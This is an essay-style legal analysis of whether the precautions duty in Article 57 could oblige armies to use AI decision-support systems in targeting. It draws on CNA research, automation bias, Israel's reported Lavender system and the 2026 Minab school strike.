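States have not yet agreed on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in November 2026 to review the convention. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the conference decides by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.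 The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status.

That same week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions, which might not include the bombing of one building. "Involved" is also vague. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon hours before it selects a target is involved, and Schmitt and Thurnher would say that this commander made the decision.

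## AI that advises commanders: evidence and objections, 2022 to 2026

Anyone who argues that Article 57 can require armies to use an AI decision-support system has to show that the system would reduce harm to civilians. CNA, a research organisation that works largely for the US government, has made the most thorough attempt to work out where such a system could.

### What the evidence covers

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) begins with the causes of that harm. CNA had by then analysed about 2,000 incidents from recent wars, including those in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. In about half of the cases in Afghanistan, US forces had mistaken the civilians for the target, although the US military had assumed that civilians died because they were near a genuine one. Many other civilians died because nobody had noticed them. They were indoors, or they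 had entered the area after the army estimated the incidental harm, sometimes just before the weapon struck.

Lewis and Ilachinski then looked for AI that might deal with these causes, and proposed starting with four programs. One would detect people entering the target area while the operators concentrate on the target. Another would compare the images used to estimate incidental harm with newer ones, and might find extra cars beside a building. A third would detect when the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the drone was following. The last would recognise protective symbols such as the red cross.

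Lewis and Ilachinski did not measure whether any of these programs reduces harm. They mention Australian field experiments in which recognising symbols proved useful, but give no figures for lives saved. They also discuss a strike in Kabul in August 2021, when an American drone crew mistook an aid worker's car for a suicide bomber's and killed ten civilians. They suggest that an alert about people entering the area might have given the decision-makers more time to look, and that a program that tracked ordinary civilian routines might have put the driver's stops in context. This is plausible, but they already knew how the strike had ended, and one case is not enough to tell how many false alarms the same programs would raise on other days. Software may also miss people in poor video. The US Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed to the mistake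 in Kabul, according to Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*.

The reductions in civilian harm that Lewis and Ilachinski report came from simpler measures. After CNA analysed incidents in Afghanistan in 2009, commanders changed their guidance on air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20% within a year. Drone operators also learned to zoom out before firing to see anyone walking into the area. Where crews already do this, an automatic alert may add little. Measures meant to protect civilians can also increase harm. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, but harm rose, since soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers.

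CNA's later paper *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorted the incidents into 12 pathways to harm and cautioned that no solution would eliminate civilian harm. No army appears to have published a field measurement showing that an AI decision-support system reduced civilian harm. Armies may have unpublished results, and a commander who has seen good ones could have a duty to use the system, though outsiders could not prove it.

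### Bad data and too much trust

Stewart and Hinds (2023), writing as advisers to the ICRC in *Algorithms of war*, accept part of the case for these tools. They argue that software that gathers and analyses information faster could help people make decisions that endanger fewer civilians. They also read the duty to verify targets as requiring the fullest possible use of available intelligence and surveillance, which helps the argument for compulsory AI.

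Their doubts concern how the software would behave in a war. Its data may be biased or wrong, and an enemy may corrupt them. When one program's output feeds another, a small error can grow until nobody can find where it began. Performance can also change over time. They cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy on a mathematical problem fell from 83.6% to 35.2% in three months. That model is now long out of date, but the same problem arises with any program its supplier keeps updating, because last year's test results may not apply to the current version.

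Some errors will fall on particular groups. Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, gives an example in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025). A program that looks for threats in the way people walk may flag a disabled civilian whose gait or walking aid did not appear in its training data. An officer who already shares the assumption behind the program's output is likely to miss the mistake.

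Automation bias makes such mistakes harder to catch. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries twice fired at friendly aircraft that the system had classified as missiles. Investigators found that the army had trained the operators to trust the software. Wolf, drawing partly on a 2024 expert report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, suggests choosing and training operators carefully, limiting their hours and giving them enough time for each review. Greipl doubts that such safeguards will be enough.

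Whether Article 57 creates a duty to use such software depends on how well people and software perform together. If the analysts in the drone case and the program each overlook one civilian in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one civilian in a hundred. But if the analysts stop watching closely because the program is running, the figure rises back towards one in ten, the rate without the program. A test of the software alone would not detect this loss of attention. Even a program that only issues warnings carries this risk, since a crew may take the absence of a warning as proof that nobody is there.

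### The stages at which an army can pick the wrong person

Israel's Lavender system is the best-known example of software that proposes people as targets. The main account of it is an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine. Wolf uses the article to illustrate his legal analysis but stresses that he does not assume it is accurate.

According to the magazine, Lavender gave most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phone or address, could raise the score. Anyone who scored above a set threshold became a proposed target. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, and often checked only that the person was male. A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted them when the person arrived home, where the attack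 would take place. Israel disputes this account. An article in JUSTICE, a journal for Jewish lawyers, says that Israeli forces use AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase and that later stages include corroboration and oversight.

Wolf divides such a process into stages. An army first decides which group it may lawfully attack. It then chooses a method for sorting individuals into members and non-members, chooses the features to look for, and does the sorting. Finally, it has to find each person and confirm their identity. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, because carelessness at one can undo careful work at another. In 1999, for example, NATO bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade because it had confused the building with another, although nobody had classed the embassy as a lawful target.

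Choosing a threshold is therefore a precaution, as is choosing between human analysts and an AI-assisted method. In one of Wolf's examples, 99% of the people listed under a strict threshold are genuine targets, but the list misses half of the group's members. A looser threshold finds more members but also lists more civilians. The commander has to weigh the civilians a stricter threshold would spare against the targets it would miss. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume in case of doubt that a person is a civilian, but gives no percentage. Vestner expects armies to choose one, perhaps 80% certainty, and argues that it cannot be lower than 50%. At 80%, a person who only just qualifies as a target has a one in five chance of being a civilian, which is a lot of doubt under a rule that presumes civilian status.

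Wolf also distinguishes two kinds of human check. The officer can look at the program's data and ask whether the result seems right, or can check something the program did not use. The reported check on Lavender's output was of the second kind. It would have caught women listed by mistake, but no men, so it was a poor safeguard for most of the people at risk.

Wolf's first suggested precaution for choosing features is to establish how often they lead the system to list civilians. This bears on the worry that an army could avoid a duty by not testing its software, because if testing is itself a feasible precaution, an army that skips it may already be in breach. But Wolf is writing about systems that an army uses to find targets. Extending a duty to test to a program the army owns but has never switched on would require a further argument.

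### Fewer mistakes per attack, more mistakes in total

Like guided bombs, AI can reduce the harm from each attack but increase the total if armies attack more often. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* cites reporting from Gaza that systems built to produce large numbers of targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm. Published data are too sparse to separate the software's effect from that of the army's other choices.

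| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in a month | 100 | 300 |
| Share with a misidentified target | 10% | 5% |
| Mistaken attacks | 10 | 15 |
| Attacks on genuine targets | 90 | 285 |

The tool halves the rate of misidentification, but it also finds targets faster, so the army makes 300 attacks instead of 100. Mistaken attacks rise from 10 to 15. They would have fallen only if the army had made fewer than 200 attacks.

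The duties in Article 57(2)(a) concern "an attack", and the tool is a precaution in each of the 300 attacks. A commander who switched it off to protest against the monthly total would double the risk of a mistake in the attack at hand. The proportionality test also compares the harm and advantage expected from a particular attack, so it does not add up mistakes across attacks. The army could add that it now makes one mistake for every 19 genuine targets instead of one for every nine, and that this may shorten the war.

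The rise could still matter under paragraph 1, which requires constant care in military operations generally. An army that sees its total rise and changes nothing is arguably not taking that care. Armies can keep such a count. CNA helped the international force in Afghanistan monitor civilian harm every month, and when some rates worsened in January 2011, headquarters changed its operations and those rates fell again. But the treaty sets no limit on the total, and lawyers disagree about how much the general duty adds.

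The other way is through the time the tool saves. In the example, the army uses all of that time for further attacks. Suppose a second check would lower the error rate from 5% to 3% but leave time for only 200 attacks. The army would make six mistakes instead of 15. Wolf counts the lost attacks as a military disadvantage, so the law does not automatically require the second check. It does require the army to ask, for each attack, whether sparing civilians is worth the delay.

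### The school at Minab

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, made these questions much less hypothetical. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support program supplied by Palantir, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes. The system reportedly incorporated Anthropic's language model Claude. American forces struck some 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*

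One of the places they hit that day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. The Associated Press found that the strike had killed more than 100 schoolchildren, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. The military had believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base, according to a CNN report that KEYT carried.

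In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Officials had ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Human Rights Watch noted that some critics also attributed targeting errors in the campaign to over-reliance on AI. Five months after the Minab school strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, according to Airwars.

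A supporter of compulsory AI can point out that, if CNN's sources are right, the software warned of the danger and people overrode it. A program that compared the target file with recent images, like the one Lewis and Ilachinski proposed, might also have revealed a school. An opponent can answer that AI helped make 1,000 strikes in a day possible, and that this pace may be why nobody checked the file again. The opponent can add that software relying on old intelligence produces the same errors faster.

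Neither side can prove its case while the investigation remains secret, because the public does not know what Maven contributed to the choice of this target. The most likely breach is the use of outdated intelligence, which does not depend on AI, since a date is enough to show that a file is years old. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using such intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026) that the Pentagon's own law of war manual lists reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals as a precaution.

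Minab also suggests that a duty merely to run a program would achieve little. The platform was running, and on CNN's account it produced the right warning. A duty to act on the warning, or at least to have a good reason for dismissing it, might have saved the children.

### Time pressure of the attacker's own making

Armies want AI largely because it speeds up decisions. Some supporters argue that faster analysis gives commanders more time to wait and watch before they fire. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies how armies choose targets. Before an attack, a careful army observes who comes and goes and at what hours. This can take a week, and software cannot shorten it. After the Kabul strike, the responsible general said there had been no time for such observation. Older footage would not have been a substitute, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people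 moved around the city.

In June 2026 Human Rights Watch argued that an attacker who shortens its own decision time by choosing an AI-enabled method cannot then cite lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. This seems sound, since otherwise an army could escape the duty to verify by going faster. But pressure the attacker creates should be distinguished from pressure caused by a perceived threat, as in Kabul, where the crew believed a bomber was about to attack the airport. A fixed site that has been in a target file for years creates no such pressure. Ezekannagha makes a similar distinction for artillery, where the law allows fewer precautions when enemy guns have just fired and may soon move than it does in a planned attack.

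An army might reply that speed has military value even against fixed targets, because a large first wave catches the enemy before it can disperse. The definition of "feasible" allows armies to take this into account. But this defence differs from having no time, because the army would be admitting that it could have checked the site and chose not to. It would have to show that the advantage of striking at that hour outweighed the risk to whoever was inside. At Minab, an up-to-date check of one building would probably have taken very little time or effort.

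### Who says there is a duty

Few lawyers have said outright that armies must use AI, though Grimal and Pollard have said so of future commanders. Margulies cites a 2019 book chapter that interpreted the duty of constant care to include efforts to use new technology, such as AI, to give the people planning attacks more information. A duty to make efforts is weaker than a duty to use a particular program, but under it a commander who never considered using AI would be hard to defend.

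Ezekannagha argues that the law does not prescribe any particular technology. But the American manual requires commanders to assess the available information in good faith, and she argues that once an army has fielded systems that sort this information, commanders must learn how they work and build them into their procedures. This comes close to a duty to use them, though she leaves open whether failing to do so would itself be a breach. She also writes that using AI can be a feasible precaution, which is the main premise of the argument from Article 57.

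Human Rights Watch, by contrast, has called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states put safeguards in place, partly because armies are fielding these systems faster than anyone can test them. A state that adopted the moratorium could hardly require its commanders to use software like Lavender. It is less clear whether the moratorium would cover the program in the drone case, since the commander had already chosen the headquarters as a target and the program would only have looked for civilians inside.
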